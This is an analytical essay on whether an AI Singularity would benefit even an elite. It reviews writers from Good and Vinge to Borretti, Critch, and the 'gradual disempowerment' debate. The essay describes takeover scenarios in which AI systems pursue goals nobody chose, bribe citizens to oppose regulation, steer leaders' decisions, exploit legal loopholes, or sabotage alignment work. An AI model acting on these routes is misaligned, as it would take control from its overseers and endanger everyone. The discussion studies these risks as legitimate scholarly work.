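# Would a technological Singularity be good even for an elite minority?

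## What the question means

A technological Singularity is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself, or drives other technology, so fast that human affairs change in ways no one can predict. Most public worry about who would profit is about people who own little. The fear is that machines will take over the work and make their owners rich, while everyone else has nothing left to sell. Some writers think the owners would lose too. Judging that claim requires defining who these owners and rulers are and what would count as a good result for them.

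### The Singularity and the people best placed to profit

The idea of runaway machine improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

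Good also tried to estimate the machine's value in money. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant. In both cases he treated humanity as a single party and did not ask which people would benefit.

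In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called this event the "Singularity". He noted that John von Neumann had already used the word, but apparently for ordinary technical progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world was already in the Singularity, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year.

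Writers now mostly call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. His proviso about docility has become a research field called alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment in this sense doesn't determine whose intentions a system serves or who benefits. A superintelligence that carried out the wishes of one company chairman would be aligned, even though the rest of humanity would have no say in what it did. If alignment fails, the system pursues something else, which endangers the chairman along with everyone else.

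The elite here are the people best placed to gain from AI: large shareholders, the heads of AI companies and top state officials. These groups have different interests. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that managers would take over from owners. *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) retells his forecast as one in which any surviving capitalists would play golf in Florida while the managers made every important decision. Milanović and Gilman add that for the past forty years the best jobs and much of the income from financial assets have gone to the same people, and that this is now ending.

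If so, a high salary is a poor guide to who belongs to the elite. Jasmine Sun reports in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has considered paying staff "long after they are no longer providing economic value". An engineer in that position would depend on the company's goodwill for her income, unless she owned a lot of its stock.

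### Where the gains could fall

The gains from a Singularity could go to nearly everyone, to an elite, or to no human. No human would gain if everyone died, or if people survived only on the margins of a world that machines ran for other purposes. An elite could also gain for a time, perhaps enormously, before losing everything along with everyone else.

Rising share prices and enormous fortunes are consistent with either a temporary or a permanent gain for the elite, so nobody can tell from them alone which is under way. How long a temporary gain lasts also matters a great deal to the people living through it. If a collapse comes after thirty excellent years, a shareholder who was seventy when they began will have had most of what she could have hoped for, but her grandchildren will not.

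If only an elite gains, the fate of the majority could range from living on a decent allowance with no influence to starving.

### Three senses of "good"

"Good for the elite" can mean that its members would live better than they do now, in health, comfort, safety and freedom. It can mean that they would hold a larger share of power than other people. Or it can mean that the Singularity is a gamble worth taking, judged beforehand by weighing each possible outcome by its probability and comparing the prospect with life without a Singularity.

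Suppose a sixty-year-old woman runs an AI company, owns ten billion dollars of its stock, and can reach a president by phone. After the Singularity, medicine gives her and everyone else another century of good health. Machines do the work of government, and no president needs to take her calls. She lives better than before but has lost nearly all her power over others. Now suppose the same course of events had initially carried a one-in-three chance of killing her. She survived and is glad it happened, but she may still have made a bad bet.

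The ruler of a ruined country may hold more power than anyone else alive and still live worse than an ordinary professional does today. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is "good for billionaires" arises because some people mean billionaires' share of power and others mean how long and how well billionaires live.

More fundamentally, Vinge doubted that the words "good" and "evil" would fit at all in an era when the most extravagant hopes had come true, since people developed them for separate minds that do not merge or copy themselves. He supposed that people could live as long as the universe lasted. After some thousands of years, a mind that stayed the same size would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person, so it would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling the enlarged being could have with the one it started as. The ordinary words still apply to the nearer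 future, in which recognisable people either keep or lose their lives, property and influence.

### From Kaczynski's two futures to the permanent underclass

The question of whether machines or a few humans would end up in charge reached a wide readership through a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it in 1998 in a partial preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to humans merging with robots. The passage troubled Joy more than the rest of the preprint. The book identifies the passage as Kaczynski's only on the next page. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning of that single passage.

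Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people can, and considers two cases. In one, people let the machines make all the decisions. Machine-made decisions bring better results, so people hand over more of them, until the system grows too complex for anyone to run and switching it off "would amount to suicide". Nobody needs to seize or surrender power for this to happen. In the other case, a "tiny elite" of humans keeps control, and the masses become a burden because no one needs their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after them, keep them busy with hobbies and treat the discontented, but this would reduce them to domestic animals.

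Kaczynski presents rule by an elite and rule by machines as alternatives, but his account of how people drift into dependence applies to a small group as well as to a whole population. An elite that owned the machines would also get better results by deferring to them, and its members would eventually be unable to follow the decisions they were approving. He gives no reason why they would stop deferring before that point. If they did not, rule by the elite would be a stage on the way to rule by machines.

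Joy drew a second route to a similar outcome from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. Placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all of those marsupials within a few thousand years of the two continents joining. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford the necessities of life. Governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output to support people, "perhaps for a long while". Without such support, rich people could pay the rising prices for longer than poor people, so an elite would outlast other humans but might not survive indefinitely.

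Seventeen years after Joy's essay, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a different form of the argument in *Know Thy Futurist* (*Boston Review*, 2017). She sorted people who forecast the future by whether they believe in a singularity and whether the future excites or frightens them. By a singularity she meant a moment when technology improves so fast that it brings about "a fundamental and meaningful technological shift of existence". She took these forecasters seriously because they have money, political power and access to the algorithms that increasingly govern other people's lives. She concluded that, for the average person, there is no difference between either side's singularity and a world where automated decisions already secretly put him on the "loser" side.

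The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to O'Neil on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He complained that she had described who the futurists were and had hardly discussed the future. He also thought she had mistaken the Singularity for a collection of near-future gadgets and treatments. He argued that a bad Singularity would kill the average person along with everyone else, "rich and poor, old and young, black and white", while a good one would end poverty and disease for all. He claimed that the triumphs of science have always benefited common people, citing the Green Revolution in farming, which saved hundreds of millions of lives in poor countries, and the drugs that have driven back malaria in Africa.

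Alexander asked whether the futurists' vision, if wholly true, would make a difference to ordinary lives. He is plainly right that it would, since extinction would affect everyone. But he did much less to rule out a Singularity that a few people survive and own. The benefits he listed reached poor people when economies still needed human labour nearly everywhere, and a Singularity might remove that need. In the passage he attacked, O'Neil gave no reason why a change as large as the futurists describe would leave ordinary lives as they were.

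The phrase "permanent underclass" is about what happens to workers once nobody needs them. It spread from jokes on the social network X into general use during 2025 and 2026. Kyle Chayka, writing in *The New Yorker* in 2025, described it as half joke and half sincere fear. Jayden Clark, a musician turned entrepreneur who runs the satirical account @creatine_cycle, warned followers that they had two years to start a podcast and escape. The joke drew on forecasts of self-improving AI. As Moneywise recounts, Leopold Aschenbrenner had written that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

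Sun wrote about the idea in the *New York Times* on 30 April 2026. In her account of the theory, people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour, after which everyone's class position freezes. The rich have superintelligent machines working for them, and everyone else lives on whatever welfare they can get. She traced "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans applied it to factory workers left behind by postwar automation. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* gives a different history, in which the word meant people who lived on welfare although they were able to work, and describes the new use as probably a coincidence. The behaviour of the poor was part of the explanation in the older policy debates, but it hardly matters in the new theory, because a diligent worker with no capital is as unemployable as an idle one.

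Sun noted that most economists and AI experts do not expect this to happen. Believers still act on it, mostly by trying to secure their own position in time. They compete for lucrative jobs at AI companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Sun that some do so despite finding the work distasteful, because they see few later chances to make money. Others start companies. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old who left Stanford for a start-up, described the mood among his peers as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation". A smaller group has turned to politics. In February 2026, several dozen AI employees and campaigners met in San Francisco at a fund-raiser for making job losses a campaign issue. Sun's industry sources were gloomier in private than on the record.

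By the summer the phrase had spread beyond its origins. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, a study of online conversation, reports that social media users criticised Aschenbrenner for using borrowed money to increase his AI holdings, and that one welcomed him "back to the permanent underclass". In August the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* printed a *Financial Times* article on the subject in Arabic. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* extends the fear to whole countries, arguing that the better AI turns out for the countries that build it, the more it may disrupt those that don't.

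All these versions assume that somebody wins. 格隆's *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A frightening concept is going round Silicon Valley"), a Chinese commentary from December 2026, challenges this assumption by asking why elites suppose that AI will hurt only ordinary people, when everyone might become equally useless.

### Three views

People who believe in a permanent underclass hold the *elite-gain view*, that a small group would gain greatly while most people gained little or lost. Support for this view comes from economic arguments that owners of capital profit when machines replace labour. In 2017, Alexander held the *broad-gain view*, that a Singularity would benefit nearly everyone if it went well. The *no-winner view* is that a Singularity would probably not be good for any human group, including the elite. The software engineer Fernando Borretti defends this view in an essay, arguing that no human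 group would keep control.

A person can hold both the broad-gain view and the no-winner view. The broad-gain view concerns only a Singularity that goes well and includes no estimate of how likely that is, so someone can accept it and still think a good outcome improbable. The elite-gain view conflicts with both. Someone who holds it must maintain that some humans would stay in control of the machines, which the no-winner view denies, and that those humans would keep most of the benefit, which the broad-gain view denies.

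The meaning of "good" also matters. As long as people have any power, some will have more than others, so a contest among humans always has a winner. The view that no one wins is therefore best read as a claim about how the elite would live and whether the gamble was worth taking.

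## Arguments that no human group would keep control

Shareholders and company heads have money and lawyers, and top officials have armies, so anyone who thinks they would lose control has to explain how. Fernando Borretti argues that the state would take the owners' property, and that rivalry between states would then force the officials out of their own governments. Other writers think nobody would have to take anything, because firms and governments could gradually stop serving human purposes while the same people stayed nominally in charge.

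### Owners with nothing to do

Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people can, and more cheaply. His scenario takes place in 2036, or more likely earlier. The only support he offers for the assumption is the speed of recent progress. He thinks nobody in 2020 would have believed that a conversation with a 2026 model was real. He claims that if machines reach that level, the rest of his argument follows.

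By then, AIs and robots do all the productive work. The state stands above them because its monopoly on violence lets it decide what counts as property. A "hair-thin" layer of shareholders sits between the two, and a few of them still hold the title of chief executive. Most other people live on welfare, or on odd jobs that still exist because customers like dealing with a human or because someone has to be legally liable for what an AI doctor does.

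Borretti then asks what the shareholders are for. Machines can run the companies. The old aristocracy supplied officers to the army, but machines can plan wars, fight them, and staff the government. The rich don't produce the culture either. The economy would therefore run well without its owners, and officials who wanted something made could ask the AIs directly.

If the premise is true, this argument shows that owners would be unnecessary, but not that they would lose anything. Heirs who have never worked and pensioners with shares keep their wealth because courts enforce property rights whatever the owner contributes. To conclude that owners would be dispossessed, Borretti must also show that the rich have too little political power to protect themselves. He calls this the crux of the disagreement and admits that he probably can't convince anyone of it in one post. He supports it with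 an imagined war but gives no evidence about what wealth can buy in politics.

Burnham's forecast that managers would take over from owners is a reason for caution about such arguments. As Milanović and Gilman recount, he thought this was already happening because the means of production were passing to the state. He counted the Soviet Union as the first managerial society, followed by Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and the United States of the New Deal. Professional managers did take over running large American companies, but the shareholders kept their ownership and grew much richer. Those shareholders still supplied savings, which a company run by AI might not need from them. Even so, owners can evidently leave the running of their companies to others for generations without losing ownership.

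One economic objection to this premise comes from David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a server can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or $50 an hour answering letters. Its owner would lose $950 an hour by switching it to letters, so he would do better to hire a person to answer them for anything under $50, even though the machine writes faster. But that wage depends on servers staying scarce. If manufacturers keep building them until an extra one costs $2 an hour to run, nobody will pay a person much more than $2 for the same letters. Some trade would still be worthwhile, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to buy food.

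Borretti concedes that a mixed economy of humans and AIs might outperform a pure AI economy because of Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, and he invites a rigorous argument that this is likely. The possibility matters to shareholders as well as workers, because a state that still depended on human effort would have a reason to respect property.

### Seizure in wartime

In Borretti's war scenario, the state wants to requisition planes and factories, and the owners complain and sue. But they have no army, and their wealth consists of legal claims that the state has so far chosen to honour. With its existence at stake, the state arrests them and takes their assets. The next day, the AI that runs the arms company Raytheon has a board of generals and members of Congress, and it resumes building missiles. Borretti doubts that anyone would intervene, since the dispossessed majority already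 hates billionaires. He adds that states wouldn't let companies own autonomous weapons, just as they don't let them own nuclear ones.

A familiar objection is that countries that respect property do better than countries that confiscate it. Borretti answers that this holds because people create the wealth by running firms, investing and staffing laboratories, and they stop trying if they expect the state to take the proceeds. An obedient AI would carry on after a confiscation, as bees do when the keeper takes their honey. This is the best-argued step in the essay, because it removes the main economic reason for a government to leave rich people alone. But it applies only once machines can do everything. Until then, human founders and investors are building the AI economy, and if they expect confiscation, they can move assets abroad or demand legal protection while they still have bargaining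 power.

Borretti says that states throughout history have done this to the powerless rich, but he gives no examples, and the American record is mixed. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he defied wartime labour rulings. The government later returned the business, which the shareholders had owned throughout. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, and the companies got them back. The Bolsheviks did nationalise Russia's large industries in June 1918 and paid the owners nothing, but they had already won a revolution against them.

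In both American cases, the government took over running the property but left the title with its owners. A similar seizure would end the owners' control, but they could still live very well if the state paid compensation. Neither case fully tests Borretti's argument, because the United States was not close to destruction in either war and its governments expected to need willing managers and investors afterwards.

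Even a complete confiscation from shareholders leaves a human group in charge. The generals and legislators on the new board command machines that follow orders, and they may benefit enormously. The view that no one wins therefore holds only if these officials lose as well.

### Leaders who are too slow

Borretti argues that officials would lose control because they are too slow. Humans sleep eight hours a night, know a fraction of what the AIs know and need food, sunlight and company. A superhuman AI could organise a counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. States that leave more decisions to AI would therefore beat states that leave fewer, just as an army with radio beats one that sends messengers by bicycle. This would happen even if no leader wanted it, because, as in natural selection, the states that delegated would be the ones that survived. Their human leaders would eventually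 have only a ceremonial role.

Borretti answers the objection that open democracies have outcompeted autocracies by pointing out that those contests were between humans. A democracy of great apes would lose to an autocracy of humans, because the difference in intelligence would matter far more than the difference in constitution. This reply works if AI is that much cleverer than people, but it gives no reason to think that no human would be in charge of the winning state's aims. A commander who lets an air-defence system fire without approval still decides which country it defends and when to seek peace. Leaders have reason to delegate the firing because it must be fast, but they can take weeks to decide what the war is for.

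Borretti responds that leaders would be choosing from options the AIs had drawn up, and that the AIs would know in advance every word the leaders were going to say. That would make the leaders' choice meaningless if the AIs used their knowledge to steer it. But an AI that wanted its president to understand the options would use the same knowledge to explain them better. This step therefore relies on some misalignment, although Borretti presents it as a result of competition alone.

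War could also leave no winners, even without any transfer of control. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes two countries that each build AI to monitor the other's weapons and retaliate against any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In a second version, the system misinforms officials who have public orders to retaliate themselves, with the same result. Either scenario would kill the elite too, and requires only a fault and a policy of answering threats with threats.

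The pressure to delegate would be weaker if leaders could agree to limit it, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks they could. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days' reading, he points out that a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If engineers had solved alignment, those people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. They would also be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better by keeping their word because each can punish cheating in later rounds. At worst, Davidson suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, then come out and take charge of whatever their AIs had won.

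Repeated interaction restrains rivals only if they expect it to continue. If one side believed that a single surprise move would settle the contest permanently, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it, and intelligent weapons could make such a move more tempting. Davidson's reply is therefore more convincing for slow economic rivalry than for the kind of war Borretti has in mind.

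Borretti ends with humans living like mice in the walls of a gigantic factory, or like pets, which "live a comfortable life, and are then euthanized". He gives no argument that the euthanasia would happen, but he does argue that a vastly superior mind would find nothing to value in human conversation or novels and would come to resent its built-in duties to people, as someone with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder resents a compulsion. If so, the machines that calmly returned to work after the confiscation would not stay obedient for long. He adds that even with perfect alignment, people would be helpless before masters who could exterminate them at any time. People would then have lost all power, but a billionaire who only wanted a long and comfortable life might still accept that.

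### The ascended economy

In Borretti's account, the owners lose their property to someone else. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes how an economy could stop serving its owners even if nobody took anything from them. Alexander called the idea speculative and credited the writer Nick Land with inspiring it.

Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology as a force for good, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the profit for some other purpose.

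Now the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change raises profits. Then an algorithmic investment fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. If this happens everywhere, algorithmic banks lend to algorithmic companies that produce goods for other algorithmic companies. Alexander called such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". Its companies could dig mines, build roads and even reach other planets, and the statistics would show healthy growth.

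He took the idea of companies without people partly from the DAO, a fund on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that had no managers and allocated its money by members' votes. The DAO could do very little, but he expected better AI to make the sort of decisions a chief executive makes.

To show how production could continue without human customers, Alexander imagined two companies. One turns steel into mining robots and sells them for money or cheap steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for money or cheap robots. They could trade indefinitely and fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted. He didn't know whether a whole economy could form such a loop, but thought a single loop would be enough.

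Alexander then raised an objection to his own story. The first companies have to sell to humans, because at first there are no other buyers. The next companies sell to those companies, and so on, so every supply chain ends with a person. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one. Ownership works the same way. A fund may own a fund that owns a company, but people put up the original money, so humans should always be "the stockholders of last resort". He then asked in brackets, "is this right?"

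The objection fails only if something breaks either the chain of purposes or the chain of ownership. The chain of purposes could break by accident. Two pricing programs once reacted to each other until they raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. That loop was harmless because it used up no resources and a person could end it once someone noticed. A loop of mines and factories would be dangerous only if it grew large before its owners noticed, or if they couldn't stop it.

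Small errors could also add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine could do something no person asked for. Alexander's example from the real economy was a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't sure whose needs that would serve. But the traders knew the platforms were for their own profit, so the plan is a better example of waste than of lost control.

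The chain of ownership would break if machines came to hold property of their own. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematics for ever. He wasn't worried, since a charity with 0.1 per cent of the money would have only 0.1 per cent of the influence. But that share could grow. If such entities started with 0.1 per cent of all wealth and reinvested everything at 10 per cent a year, while human wealth grew at 7 per cent because people spend some of their returns, the machines would own as much as all humans together after about 250 years. Human owners could prevent this by taxing the machines or by spending less, provided they still controlled the law. Old fortunes might also shrink relative to new human ones, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects, but that wealth would stay in human hands.

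Finally, the companies could misread what their owners want. An AI with the goal of maximising shareholder value might destroy South America for a profit and kill many of its shareholders, because nobody had told it that they should be kept alive to benefit. Alexander thought that laws would restrain such companies poorly, since a superintelligence would look for loopholes and usually find one. The owners would still legally own the companies, but this would not protect them. This is the most serious of his routes, a failure of alignment in a commercial setting.

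In the first comment under Alexander's post, a reader named Graeme objected that the economy could replace its managers and investors but not its seven billion consumers. Even if most people became obsolete within a few years, a few million extremely rich humans would remain. Borretti's answer to who would pay for everything is that the state taxes the machines' activity, buys missiles and hands out welfare, which pays for food and rent. An economy does need buyers, but these can include governments ordering weapons and companies ordering robots. What people want will shape production only as far as they have money to spend, so the objection depends on who owns things and who can tax them.

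Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. If progress were slower, he expected the first couple of years of an ascended economy to be tolerable, and said giving every citizen a few shares would make it very good for a time.

### The production web

Critch lists the ascended economy among the forerunners of his own story, the "production web". He adds an explanation of why nobody could stop it.

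The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that they let it do nearly all of their jobs, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, because they close deals faster than humans can. Soon they need nothing from outside their network. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages. In principle each company maximises production in its industry, but its real objectives are a huge set of numbers produced by training that nobody can interpret.

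Critch retells the story with the engineers automated before the managers, and then with banks and regulators that try to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result no matter which person or machine carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different moments and someone who wanders off comes back. In the production web, competition keeps the outcome the same. A company that refuses to automate loses its place to one that automates. When some governments demand detailed reports, companies move to countries that ask for less, and the strict countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

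The elite do badly in this story even though nobody attacks them. Board members find it increasingly hard to tell whether their companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. Courts can't help, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying plenty of cheap goods. In a faster version, automated organisations give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. By the time everyone understands what is happening, the factories are well defended and people depend on them to live. In one version, governments could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The machines can do without farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and they eventually use them up or ruin them.

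Competition alone doesn't explain why Critch's scenario ends in extinction. A company that served its shareholders could be just as automated and fast, and could pass them the profits. Davidson says a human can compete by letting AIs make as much money as possible for him without any supervision. Critch gets from automation to extinction by giving the companies objectives that no human chose. Competition still matters, because a board that stops to check what its AI is really pursuing loses ground to rivals, and a company with a suspect but profitable system is hard to hold back.

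It may also tempt owners who know the danger. Critch quotes the research group AI Impacts on a businessman, Bob, whose AI gives him a better deal than an honest AI would. The result is that "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob may be content with that, but if enough owners make the same choice, the next generation of the elite could inherit nothing.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) combines these mechanisms into a general theory. It argues that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials and so have to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over those roles, the implicit influence disappears, and the explicit influence weakens without it.

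In the economy, people first lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than ever but have less and less say over where resources go, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Similarly, a government that gets its tax revenue from machines and uses machines for policing and administration can ignore its citizens without going bankrupt or facing a mutiny.

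People could also lose control of culture, though this is less obvious. In the past, societies dropped customs and beliefs that left their members too sick, idle or few to keep the society going. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt ideas that harm people and still prosper. AI would also produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to, so it would help shape the tastes and opinions that guide how they shop and vote.

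Each loss of influence makes the others worse. Companies that earn money without human workers can spend it on lobbying for looser rules and on media that present automation as progress. Voters who have come to trust machines more than politicians support handing more public decisions over to them. The state then has less reason to protect the jobs and customs that gave people influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible even if no AI tries to seize power, and that it could permanently disempower humanity.

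Under this argument, even powerful people could lose control, because power could pass to AI systems rather than gather in a small human group. Politicians would keep their offices and sign the laws, but they would turn to AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and even explain existing law. Other AI systems would then carry the laws out. Officials might eventually come to see human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

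### Would powerful people lose too?

Davidson accepts much of this argument for ordinary citizens but not for those at the top. He argues that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, competition among copies would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50 per cent. Rich humans would also remain the main customers for culture. He concludes that the process would concentrate power in a few hands, and that the paper gives little reason to think everyone would lose power unless the AIs are misaligned. He finds it hard to see, concretely, how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose control. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

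Whether leaders keep control depends largely on whom the AIs are aligned with. Defenders of the paper expect a ministry's AI to serve the ministry and a company's AI to serve the company, with no special loyalty to the minister or chief executive. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King can't spend the taxes it collects. A president could become a similar figurehead if the state's AIs followed its procedures and interests and treated his wishes as one input among many. He could prevent this by having the AIs obey him personally, but that would amount to a dictatorship, which others in the state would have strong reasons to resist.

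This is a gap in Davidson's argument, but it doesn't establish the no-winner view. An AI that faithfully served a democratic state's stated purposes would protect its people, including the rich. They would lose influence over decisions but might live very well.

Davidson also doubts that AIs would stay somewhat misaligned without plotting against anyone, which is the case where the theory is most distinctive. Companies in that position would set millions of AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If those AIs were roughly trustworthy, they would probably improve alignment, and each improvement would help with the next. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. He allows that AIs might fall between these cases, caring about their rewards and not about helping, but he expects people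 to notice.

Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of the theory. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and big profits for anyone who uses slightly misaligned systems. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that an AI may spend resources on whatever it likes, or that nobody should worry about what happens in twenty years. They prefer AIs that play down the risks. Sensible investors also have to use misaligned AI to keep their share, and their numbers shrink. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected. But he deliberately left out any stage in which a small elite held all the power, because he thought such an elite would be hard to dislodge. On his account, the elite are more likely to lose if many competing groups still have power than if a few people have already secured it.

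The economist Tyler Cowen was more dismissive. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he called the theory one of the smarter arguments he had seen but asked when humans had ever been in control. He noted that people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money, and he expected ownership of AI to stay spread out. He argued that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite like this except against extreme criminals. He saw no reason why American and Chinese AIs should collude against people, and thought "checks and balances forever" was much more likely.

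Cowen's point about collusion is a good reply to the fear that AIs will conspire, but it is much weaker against Kulveit and Critch, who argue that humans could lose control through competition. American and Chinese AIs that never cooperate could still push both governments to delegate more. Spread-out ownership would give more people a stake in the outcome, but by Davidson's reasoning it could make it harder to agree to slow down.

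The researcher Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, questioned whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power would be bad at all. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret that the Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy. He was asking whether the change would be good from an impartial point of view, rather than for the group that loses power. His argument is a fair answer to anyone who treats every relative loss as a disaster, but it would not reassure a group facing an absolute loss.

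### Law, politics and resistance

All these scenarios depend on people letting them happen. Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, objects that law and democracy react to events. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar objection in the paper *Why do we need social singularity?*. He examined the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He found that every feedback in them makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks history makes this unlikely, because people interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. Different countries would also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

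However, resistance has to come in time, and gradual losses are easy to miss. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions follow a familiar pattern of responding to visible crises and neglecting slow ones. Each emergency uses up the money and experts that prevention would have needed, so officials rely more heavily on AI and become less able to question it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as formal rights to contest decisions. Those figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observations of any government, so they illustrate the argument without adding evidence for it.

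The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects people to lose control by default even if every AI obeys its user, because they would keep choosing to hand over a little more. He knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible. Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason for hope, because it would give people time to study the process and use AI against it. Davidson also argues that if everyone were losing in absolute terms, everyone would have a strong reason to act.

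The elite would have the most to lose in that case and the best means of responding, but they might not decide how society reacts. Jedlička expects major social conflict to accompany the spread of AI, possibly well before machines could run an economy by themselves. Angry voters might force governments to keep people in charge of important decisions, which would protect the elite from the machines. They might also vote to take the AI companies away from their shareholders, who would then lose their property without a war and long before they became unnecessary.

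## Economic models of who would own the economy

Several economists and essayists argue that the owners of machines that do all the work would do extremely well if no army seizes the data centres, courts keep enforcing contracts, and voters leave shareholders' wealth alone. Others expect the present owners' share of the economy to shrink through ordinary business even under those conditions. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an owner's wealth can grow while her share of the economy shrinks.

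### Money that can buy talent

Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, published one of the most widely read versions of the elite-gain view in late 2024. He starts by observing that it is surprisingly hard to buy brilliant work. Rich people who want to hire a genius often can't tell who is one, and geniuses are rare and tend to have aims of their own. Samuel Langley had generous funding for his flying machine, but the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, flew first.

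AI that replaced all human labour would remove these obstacles. Once an AI could do research as well as the best scientist, anyone with enough computers could run a thousand copies of it, which would cost less than hiring the scientist and would work on whatever the buyer wanted. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without finding a single human founder. Money would buy results more reliably than ever, and people without it would lose the usual way of getting it, which is to be unusually good at something.

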